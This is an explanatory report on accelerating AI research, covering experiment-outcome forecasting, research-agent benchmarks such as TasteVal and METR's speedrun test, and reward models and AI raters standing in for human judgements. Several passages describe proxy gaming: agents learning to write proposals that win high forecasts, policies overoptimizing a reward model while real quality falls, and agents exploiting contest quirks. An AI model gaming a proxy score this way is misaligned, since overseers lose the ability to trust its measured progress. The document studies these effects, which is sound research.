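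In the same setting, which trains a model with about 100 million parameters, Wang and colleagues also tested ways of choosing three changes out of 16. They measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16 in bits per byte, a form of the loss. The shortfall was 0.0132 with random choices, 0.0028 with forecasts based on general knowledge and 0.0007 with records. General knowledge provided most of the benefit. The further improvement with records, 0.0021, is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, 0.0054, so it may partly reflect luck.

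A longer test had eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates and three selections. After 24 selections, the best gain was 15.8% higher with records from the same setting than without records, and 11.6% higher with records from other settings. But the test replayed experiments that Wang and colleagues had already run. New candidates arrived on a fixed schedule, and each was a change to the same starting point, so the forecaster couldn't build on a discovery or propose the next experiment in response to a surprising result.

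*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, uses 1,173 experiments sampled from 120 real research attempts at four tasks. In these attempts, people and AI models chose each experiment after seeing earlier results. The forecaster read each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt, then predicted the experiment's score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the prediction errors by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Using the previous experiment's score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608.

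No forecaster can get the error down to zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and estimated the unavoidable error to be at least 0.211. The best models have an error of about 0.41, which means they have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. The estimate of 0.211 leaves out differences in how an agent might implement the same description, so models may already be closer to the true limit. But the October 2030 date comes from an S-shaped curve that Jaffe and Sherburn set to level off at 0.211, so it assumes that forecasts will eventually be about as good as they can be, which the data so far can't confirm.

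### Ranking candidates inside a research agent

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether better forecasts help an agent find better solutions. The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine learning tasks. Normally it writes one new version of its program, runs it and builds on the best version so far. In this study, it wrote 15 versions at each step, a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Foster and colleagues used comparisons because language models had proved unreliable at predicting scores directly.

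The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The agent took 14.9 hours to reach the score it had previously reached in 24, a speedup of 1.6 times. In a second version, another agent ran small pilot experiments before each choice. This slowed progress at first, but the final score was 0.729. The gains are modest and uneven. A randomly chosen run with either method beat one without it about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the uncertainty range was barely above 50%.

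Foster and colleagues also calculated the score for perfect choices, 0.748, by running all 15 versions at each step and counting only the winner's time. By this measure, reading the code captured about 42% of the possible gain and pilot experiments captured about 70%. An agent with 15 chips could run all the versions at once and get most of the benefit of perfect choices without any predictions. Here too, prediction mainly makes up for a shortage of chips, saving time because a single chip has to run the versions one after another.

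Even a very short pilot experiment makes predictions much more accurate. Three leading models compared pairs of versions from older runs and picked the better one 65–67% of the time by reading alone. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of experiments, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. The pilots usually ran simplified programs, and some simplifications reduced accuracy. Removing the schedule that lowers the learning rate, for instance, reduced it substantially.

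### Stopping a run on the strength of a forecast

A forecaster can also wait until a run has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and had language models predict the rest of each curve from its first 20%, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining, the best language model was only slightly better than a program that used only the curve. The advantage was much larger on the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, but the forecasts were much less accurate there.

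Zhao and colleagues then replayed ten pretraining sweeps, in which a team trains the same kind of model with different settings. After 20% of the training, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per sweep to continue. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final result and the best one was within 1% of the sweep's range of results. Matching this by continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark required more than one run per sweep, so the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget in one group of sweeps and 42.6% in the other. The forecasts gave no such advantage on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

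This can save time as well as chips. In the earlier example of 16 settings and 16-day runs, with enough chips for all of them, successive halving identified the winner on day 8. A forecast at the 20% mark would identify a likely winner after 3.2 days. The finished model would still take 16 days, but work that depends only on which setting is best could start almost five days sooner.

Predicting which runs will fail is harder. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best practical monitor caught 41% of the failing runs in advance. An agent therefore still needs to check runs regularly for faults.

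### A decision to skip or run

Whether an agent should act on a forecast depends on how likely it is to be wrong, what a mistake would cost and what the run would cost:

run the experiment if (chance that the forecast is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of the run)

Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, ten of which would help, and its forecaster is right 82% of the time about both good and bad ideas. The 82% is Opus 5.5's accuracy at predicting the direction of a change, and the other numbers are invented.

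| | All ideas | Predicted to help | Predicted not to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would help | 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Would not help | 90 | 16.2 | 73.8 |
| Total | 100 | 24.4 | 75.6 |

If the agent runs only the ideas the forecaster recommends, it needs about three runs to find each good idea instead of ten, but it misses 18% of the good ideas. Only 2.4% of the rejected ideas would have helped, so skipping them is nearly always right. If a run takes four days, testing a rejected idea is worthwhile only if a good idea would save more than 168 days.

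But the same forecaster isn't reliable enough to replace the runs it recommends, because about 66% of the recommended ideas don't help. If the agent builds on one without testing it, and a mistake takes ten days to discover and undo, the expected loss is 6.6 days, more than the four days the run takes. Skipping the test saves time on average only if a mistake takes less than about six days to discover and undo.

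These thresholds depend heavily on the share of good ideas. If half of the ideas are good, only 18% of the recommended ones fail, and the agent can skip the test unless a mistake would waste more than 22 days. But 18% of the rejected ideas are then good, so rejecting ideas without a test is riskier. An agent should therefore use forecasts mainly to reject ideas when good ones are rare, and can use them more often to accept ideas when most work.

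The forecasts add little to the cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that forecasts for 16 candidates cost about $6.30, while a typical run costs about $127. The forecasts cover their cost if they prevent one unnecessary run in every 20 rounds of 16 forecasts, as long as they don't reject anything valuable. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose that uses at most a thirteenth of the chip time of the much larger models it was compared with.

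The calculation uses average accuracy, but an agent needs to know how likely a particular forecast is to be wrong. Models were bad at judging this in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Leading models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. When experts thought a question could be answered without an experiment, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 5% when they thought it couldn't. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they were very confident. An expert could therefore skip some experiments fairly safely, but a model with the same average accuracy could not. These scores can't be compared directly with those for machine learning, because many of the machine learning questions offered only two answers.

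### Ideas unlike past ones

Forecasts are less accurate for experiments unlike earlier ones, which are the experiments research gains most from. Zhao and colleagues measured a numerical forecaster's skill on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value. It scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep and 0.28 when it didn't. In *MLE-World*, general statistics about a task were enough to predict many of the scores, so a forecaster can look accurate without predicting the effect of the proposed change. Looking up a similar program rarely showed why a new one failed, because a single different line can cause a different error.

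Past records can also mislead. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of the Muon optimizer that had usually helped in other settings. A simple statistical method based on similar past changes predicted a gain of 0.018. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant worsened the result by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035, presumably because it accounted for the existing optimizer.

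Language models can therefore do more than look up precedents. Zhao and colleagues found further evidence in 72 small training runs they ran themselves. Half the runs included a code change that took effect only after the part of the run shown to the models. From the description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. But the change stopped part of the model being trained from learning, and an expert could probably have guessed that this would raise the loss. Predicting the effect of a new architecture is much harder.

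### Overestimated ideas and unchecked chains

Choosing the highest forecast from a long list favours ideas that the forecaster overestimates. Suppose each forecast is the true gain plus an independent error with the same variance, which gives an R² of 0.5. The top-ranked of 16 ideas will then have, on average, a predicted gain of about 2.5 standard deviations of the true gain, but an actual gain of only 1.25. With 1,000 ideas, the predicted gain is 4.6 and the actual gain is 2.3. A longer list still leads to a better choice, but it also widens the gap between predicted and actual gain.

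If forecasts are typically about twice too high, the agent can correct them by halving each one. This stops working if the agent learns to write proposals that get high forecasts. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to train agents that generate ideas. They checked it for superficial biases and found that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it pick them. But in 289 automatically designed checks, its average accuracy was 81.3% when the better idea had more of some feature, such as complexity, and 68.5% when it had less. Training could therefore teach an agent to add such features whether or not they help. Wang and colleagues mention a system that trains agents on predicted scores but includes some real runs to correct the bias.

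Errors also build up along a chain of predictions, as they do with choices based on small models: at 82% accuracy, ten independent predictions are all right only 14% of the time. The agent could check several steps with a single run and test them one by one only if that run fails. For groups of *m* steps that are each right with probability *p*, the average number of runs per step is

1/*m* + 1 − *p*ᵐ

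At 82% accuracy, the best group size is three, and a chain of 100 steps still needs about 78 runs. At 95% accuracy, groups of five reduce this to about 43. Moderately accurate forecasts can therefore help researchers choose experiments, but replacing many of the runs in a chain requires higher accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tested only single ideas and left sequences of ideas for future work.

### Where the records come from

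The most accurate forecasts in these studies depend on experiments already run. Producing the records that Wang and colleagues used took 171,862 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $516,000 at their assumed price of $3 per hour. If forecasts let a team run only three of 16 candidates, each round saves about $1,645, so recovering that cost would take over 300 rounds. A company that has been running experiments for years already has such records, though perhaps not in a usable form. Zhao and colleagues found that all forecasting methods lost most of their skill on public runs with sparse logs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error by 39%, and the benefit grew as the collection got larger and contained closer matches.

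The records also have to stay current. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same examples, and it reached only 53.7%. Its general training data ended almost three years before GPT-4.1's. They suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research.

Relying on forecasts can make the records worse. An agent that runs only the ideas it expects to work will rarely find out which rejected ideas would have succeeded, so its mistakes about them will go uncorrected. Foster and colleagues report a related bias in their test data. The original agent spent more time on versions with good early scores, which gave those versions more chances to look best in the end. A company that uses forecasts to save runs therefore still has to run some experiments it expects to fail.

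## Choosing and designing better experiments

A forecaster can only choose among experiments that someone has already thought of. Designing new ones is a separate skill, and it lowers *N*, the number of cycles that must run one after another. In the ten-cycle project, halving *N* saved more time than any other single change.

The researcher trying to fix padded answers lost a cycle through poor design. If she had decided beforehand what to do if the coding score fell, she could have trained a version with code exempt from the length penalty in the same round. She also didn't know how much that score varies between identical runs. If it often moves by two points, a one-point drop may be noise, and she may not have needed the second cycle.

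### How much a result can teach

An experiment's expected information gain is the average amount by which its result will reduce the researcher's uncertainty, measured in bits. For a question that a run will settle with a clear yes or no, where *p* is the probability she gives to yes, it is

expected information gain = −*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)

If both answers are equally likely, the run gives 1 bit of information. If she can predict the answer with 90% confidence, it gives 0.47 bits on average. Nine times out of ten her prediction is right and she learns only 0.15 bits, and one time in ten it is wrong and she learns 3.3 bits. At 99% confidence the average is 0.08 bits. Other things being equal, she should therefore test whatever she is least sure about.

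Choosing experiments whose outcomes are about equally likely can shorten a project. Suppose a team has made eight changes to a training program at once, and one of them has broken it. Undoing the changes one at a time takes 4.4 runs on average to find the faulty one. The first run has a 7-in-8 chance of leaving the program broken, so it gives only 0.54 bits of information on average. Undoing four changes at once gives a full bit, and three such runs give the 3 bits needed to identify one change out of eight. A team with seven free chips could test seven of the changes separately in a single round, so careful design matters most when runs must be done one after another.

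Noise reduces the information in a result. In the earlier example, scores varied by a standard deviation of two points between identical runs. If one of two methods is a point better and the team has no idea which, a single run of each puts the better one ahead only 64% of the time. That result provides just 0.06 bits of information about which method is better. Eight runs of each put the better method ahead 84% of the time, which provides 0.37 bits. The team needs to know how large the noise is to decide how many runs to do, so a few repeats of the unchanged baseline are often the best first experiment.

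Bits also don't account for the time a wrong guess would waste, which the earlier rule for skipping runs includes. By that rule, settling a question is worth six days if the team is 90% sure of the answer and a wrong guess would waste 60 days. Settling a question with even odds is worth only two days if a wrong guess would waste four, although it gives about twice as many bits. If the team would take the same next step whatever the result, the run is worth nothing for that decision. Writing down beforehand what each outcome would change takes little time and helps the team find and drop such runs.

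None of this helps if experimental results are unrelated to each other. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if the quality of every possible design were an independent random draw, AI wouldn't speed up innovation at all, because the only way to learn a design's quality would be to test it. If the possibilities have some hidden structure, AI could help a great deal. Machine learning clearly has some structure, since the forecasters in the previous section did better than chance. It is much less clear how much structure there is among methods that differ greatly from known ones.

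### Separating causes

A single score for a whole method doesn't show which part of it worked. Suppose a baseline scores 70, and a new method that combines a new data representation with a new training objective scores 75. If the representation alone would score 77, the objective lowers the score by two points and should be removed. If the representation alone would score 70, the whole gain comes from adding the objective. It may not be possible to test the objective alone, because it may depend on the new representation.

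*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that plans around such dependencies. For each design decision, the agent records the predicted effect, the conditions it requires and the result that would count as success. It then compares the method with and without that decision, keeping everything the decision relies on. To test the objective in this example, it would compare the two parts together against the representation alone. It would judge the representation by whether it has the property the objective needs, even if the representation alone doesn't raise the score.

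On 36 tasks in programming and model development, the agent's mean score was 0.646, compared with 0.583 for Terminus-2, another agent that used the same language model. The two systems differ in more than how they plan comparisons, so the scores don't isolate the effect of that planning. The extra runs also take time, but they are worthwhile when they prevent several rounds of building on a part that hurts performance.

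### How TasteVal measures experimental taste

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal, whose prediction test appeared in the previous section, mainly to measure how well a model designs experiments and learns from them. Most tests of research agents measure this skill together with programming. TasteVal separates the two by splitting the work between a Researcher, the model under test, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder implements it, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them or suggesting what to do next. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder doesn't know whether it is working for a model or a person. Separate AI monitors check that the Researcher's descriptions leave no research decisions to the Coder and that the Coder's reports contain no advice.

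The eight tasks cover choosing training data, pretraining, fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and similar work. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings, and the goal is the lowest average loss across the languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline for judging later selections.

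Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip, within 120 hours of wall-clock time. Only one experiment can run at a time, so the budget is serial. Idle time on the chip doesn't count towards the 40 hours, and there is no set limit on how much the Researcher can think.

For comparison, 24 people with relevant research experience, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked with the same Coder and budgets. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt on each became the expert baseline.

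The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert baseline needed / hours the model needed

Both figures refer to the same score, the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert's final score is one the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final score is one the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1 on another average to 2.

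This has a drawback for very strong and very weak models. Once a model passes the expert's best score, scoring higher doesn't raise its multiplier. So Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4. They then convert the results using models they can compare with two of the reference points.

### Fewer chip hours for the same score

They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them at their highest reasoning settings, except GPT-5.2, which is shown at "high".

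| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
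| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best experts to reach the same score. This comparison favors the humans, because it uses the models' average run and the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a person, including salary. But the interval around the chip-time estimate is wide, because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more.

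The median model run took 48 hours, and the chip was busy for about 40 of them. Even if thinking and coding had been instant, a typical run would have been only 1.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining gain has to come from needing fewer chip hours, which is what the multiplier measures.

If the multiplier of 2.3 carried over to the ten-cycle project with its fast agent, the time saved would depend on whether the agent ran shorter experiments or needed fewer cycles. Shorter experiments with the same number of cycles would cut the 60.8 days to about 38. Cutting the number of cycles by a factor of 2.3 would also reduce the time spent waiting for people, and the project would take about 26 days. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and Opus 5.5 only 24, but these counts aren't comparable, so they aren't good evidence that the agent would need fewer cycles. Fable 5.1, for instance,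 often put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

Since December 2025, the frontier models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The table suggests why the trends differ. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier only 1.7-fold, whereas from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% and the multiplier 2.7-fold. Experts improve quickly in the first hours and slowly at the end, so near their level a slightly better result corresponds to many more hours of computation. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the part of the curve where experts' progress slows, rather than from a sudden jump in skill. The saved hours are real in either case, but the trend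 would be different on a task where the curve flattens later.

The break is fairly robust. When Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models and resampled the data, the break still appeared in 82% of the samples. They are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier.

### Thinking while an experiment runs

An agent can use the time it spends waiting for a result to think. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with a version of Opus 5.0 that couldn't go idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. Writing 200,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 100 tokens per second, while dividing 40 chip hours among about 23 experiments gives each about 1.7 hours. The agent could therefore do the extra thinking in time it would otherwise have spent waiting.

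On six of the tasks, this version needed 1.38 times less computation than Opus 5.0 at its normal maximum, but cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. However, the rest of the evidence also suggests that more thinking helps. In the main results, Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 with low reasoning effort, 0.97 with medium and 1.29 with maximum. The version that kept thinking also behaved differently, often writing down numerical predictions before the results came in, listing conditions for stopping a run early and searching the literature more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt instead of 1.25.

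If the gain is real, thinking can partly replace experiment compute, which is the issue in the dispute over the elasticity of substitution. But these results come from adding thinking once to small experiments, so they can't show what would happen with a thousand times as much thinking.

### Noise, hidden goals and invention

In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it often spent time on an experiment without knowing how informative the result was. This seems easy to fix with an instruction or some training, but the results don't include a test of such a fix.

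Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the roles separated and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

An unclear goal appears to be a larger handicap. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and the validation data, and told the Researcher only that a hidden test would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06, though neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had worked with the visible score, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't see it. Both models built their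 own tests in nearly every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access classify 540 final submissions from the models by how new their ideas were. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts and a few changed a part's structure. None contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Submissions that combined or changed known parts were more common in runs with higher multipliers.

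The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a part. So the absence of inventions is weak evidence that models are less original than people. The limit of 40 hours on one chip may simply favor good combinations of known methods.

TasteVal's tasks make good experimental design easier in other ways. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and every experiment fits on one chip. A design for a large language model has to work at a size where the researcher can run only a few trials. The Researcher also receives the problem, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model would choose a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn list both limits themselves. The benchmark is good evidence that models can now get more out of a fixed number of chip hours than strong researchers when the goal is clear and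 feedback is quick.

### Agents and people with the same budget

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has a test that starts from a much harder position. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. A company usually gets more progress from the agent below that budget and from human researchers above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, so the obvious improvements were gone. Two prolific contributors estimated that six records, which together saved 9.8%, took about 140 hours of work. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates from the code of all the records, and calculated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

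Six models then worked on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for chips and model use and 32 chips available at once. METR re-ran the results many times and found that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had also reported progress, but it was all noise, so their horizons were zero. Agents are at particular risk of chasing noise because they try so many things. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, and the luckiest of 650 equally good variants will look about three standard deviations better than it is.

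The dollar figures depend heavily on the guess about human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if people can get a 1% gain for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the same gain costs them $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some ideas relied on quirks of the contest, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss.

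Experiments accounted for 70–90% of spending in most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would have saved money without finding more. One of the human contributors likewise said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each contributor had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and had spent most of their working time on ideas that failed. But ideas may not be the bottleneck when each experiment takes a week.

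### Low and high apples

In TasteVal, models match or beat experts for a thirtieth of the money, yet in the speedrun $10,000 bought about 1%. Newer models explain some of the difference, since METR didn't test Opus 5.5. The starting point probably explains more. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. With *λ* as the share of apples within its reach,

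apples left = *λ* · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the money spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The left-hand term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the other is the high apples, which only people can reach.

The table uses invented values. The agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per $1,000).

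| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 38% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 86% |

The agent and human researchers are level at about $9,200, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the agent a second time with the same budget would add almost nothing. A company with more to spend should switch to people after about $2,600, well before the horizon. By then the agent has made most of the easy gains, and the next dollar achieves more when spent on a researcher.

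Each TasteVal task starts with all the improvements, including the easy ones, still to be found. The speedrun had few easy improvements left, and some of the later records already included improvements found by AI. The model therefore predicts the results of both tests reasonably well, although it wasn't fitted to either.

Cunningham and Shetty call improvements within the agents' reach shallow and the others deep. The Muon optimizer, which a person invented for the speedrun, is a deep improvement. It cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems gained about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow code with faster library calls and the other by merging two chip operations. Deep improvements take more effort for people too. METR estimates that an original change to the speedrun takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gained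 as one copied from elsewhere.

Shallow search is very effective when feedback is fast. In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small model in runs of about five minutes. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. An agent needs little judgment about which changes to try when each failure takes only minutes. If each run took a week, 700 runs in sequence would take over 13 years. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect relatively few easy improvements in pretraining and many in the software around a finished model.

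The model implies that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, after which the work returns to people. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if the newly picked apples extend the next generation's reach enough. This requires *f*(*λ*) · *β* > 1, where *f*(*λ*) is the density of apples at the agents' current reach and *β* is the extra reach gained per apple. Nobody has measured either quantity. The model also makes two simplifications that matter for waiting time. It treats progress as a result of thinking alone, with no limit on experiments, and it assumes that human discoveries don't create new low apples. Muon probably did create some, since a new optimizer has settings that agents can tune.

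### Which problem to work on

Choosing a problem takes a different kind of taste. *TastyBench*, a forum post from December 2025, calls it strategic taste and contrasts it with the tactical choice of how to pursue the problem. Good tactical choices on the wrong problem still waste every research cycle. *TastyBench* reports that models did badly at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but it also says that citations may be a poor measure of a good project.

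Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used experts' opinions instead. They had Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

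Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. With that many pairs, a guesser's score would typically vary by about five percentage points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. But guessing wouldn't explain why Fable 5 improved steadily with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

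Some of the errors look fixable. Models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

The researchers' own judgements may not be reliable. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models could form a considered opinion in that time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether the preferred ones would have led to better research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard, the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave to 1,099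 machine learning projects. Soundness is easier to judge than importance, but a sound project may still not be worth doing.

Opus 5.0 beat the best experts on TasteVal's average but was near chance on TASTE. These results are compatible because in TasteVal it got a score after every experiment and could correct its mistakes. A research direction may take months to give such feedback. People can teach models little about choosing directions unless they first agree among themselves. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed with another researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, partly because some researchers had misread a proposal the first time.

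## Simulating human judgements

A program scores each TasteVal experiment within minutes. But no program can compute whether people prefer shorter answers, whether customers manage to get a refund from a support agent, or whether students learn more with an AI tutor, so research cycles that test such things have to wait for people. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly replaced these people with models that imitate their ratings, conversations and survey answers. A simulated answer arrives in seconds, but it only shortens a project if it leads to the same decision as a real answer would.

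### Why some human data takes minutes and some takes months

A rater needs about a minute to choose between two short answers. Ten thousand choices take about 167 hours, so 200 raters could finish them within an hour, but finding raters and checking for careless ones takes longer. User studies are slower because each participant has to hold a whole conversation or complete a task. Expert grading is slower still, because few people can judge a proof or a diagnosis and most of them have other work. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) also lists recruitment and participants' fatigue among the reasons human experiments are hard to scale.

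Adding people shortens all of these waits, but it doesn't help when the effect itself takes time to appear. A company that wants to know whether people rely too much on an assistant after a month of use has to wait a month, however many participants it recruits.

Training needs far more ratings than testing does. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 updates and 1,000 answers per update needs a million ratings. At a minute each, they would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Even with unlimited raters on standby, the run would take almost 17 hours longer, because each update has to wait for its ratings.

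### Reward models

Developers therefore use a reward model, such as the scoring model in the padded-answers project. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit people's actual choices. It can then score a million answers without further human feedback.

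The trouble starts when another model trains to get high scores from it. As with forecasts of experiments, the highest scores increasingly go to answers that the reward model overestimates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Real ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the public. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then checked how the large one scored the answers that the small ones liked best. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the real gain followed

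real gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of six answers gains 0.74, and picking the best of 150 gains 1.00, the peak. Picking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, but the reward model's score keeps rising, so a team that looked only at that score would believe it was still making progress.

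Larger reward models and more ratings raise the peak. Combining several reward models also helps, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that the combined models tend to make similar errors. The more dependable remedy is to stop, collect human ratings of the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Each round then has to wait for people again, so a reward model reduces these waits but doesn't remove them.

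### Language models as raters and graders

Training a reward model still requires human ratings. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced some of these ratings with written principles. A language model chose between two answers based on a principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and these choices trained the reward model. People still rated answers for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they only had to write the principles.

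*RLAIF* (2023), a Google paper whose title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, compared a summarization model trained on AI ratings with one trained on human ratings. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to those of a baseline fine-tuned only on example summaries 71% of the time, and the human-trained model's 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about equally often.

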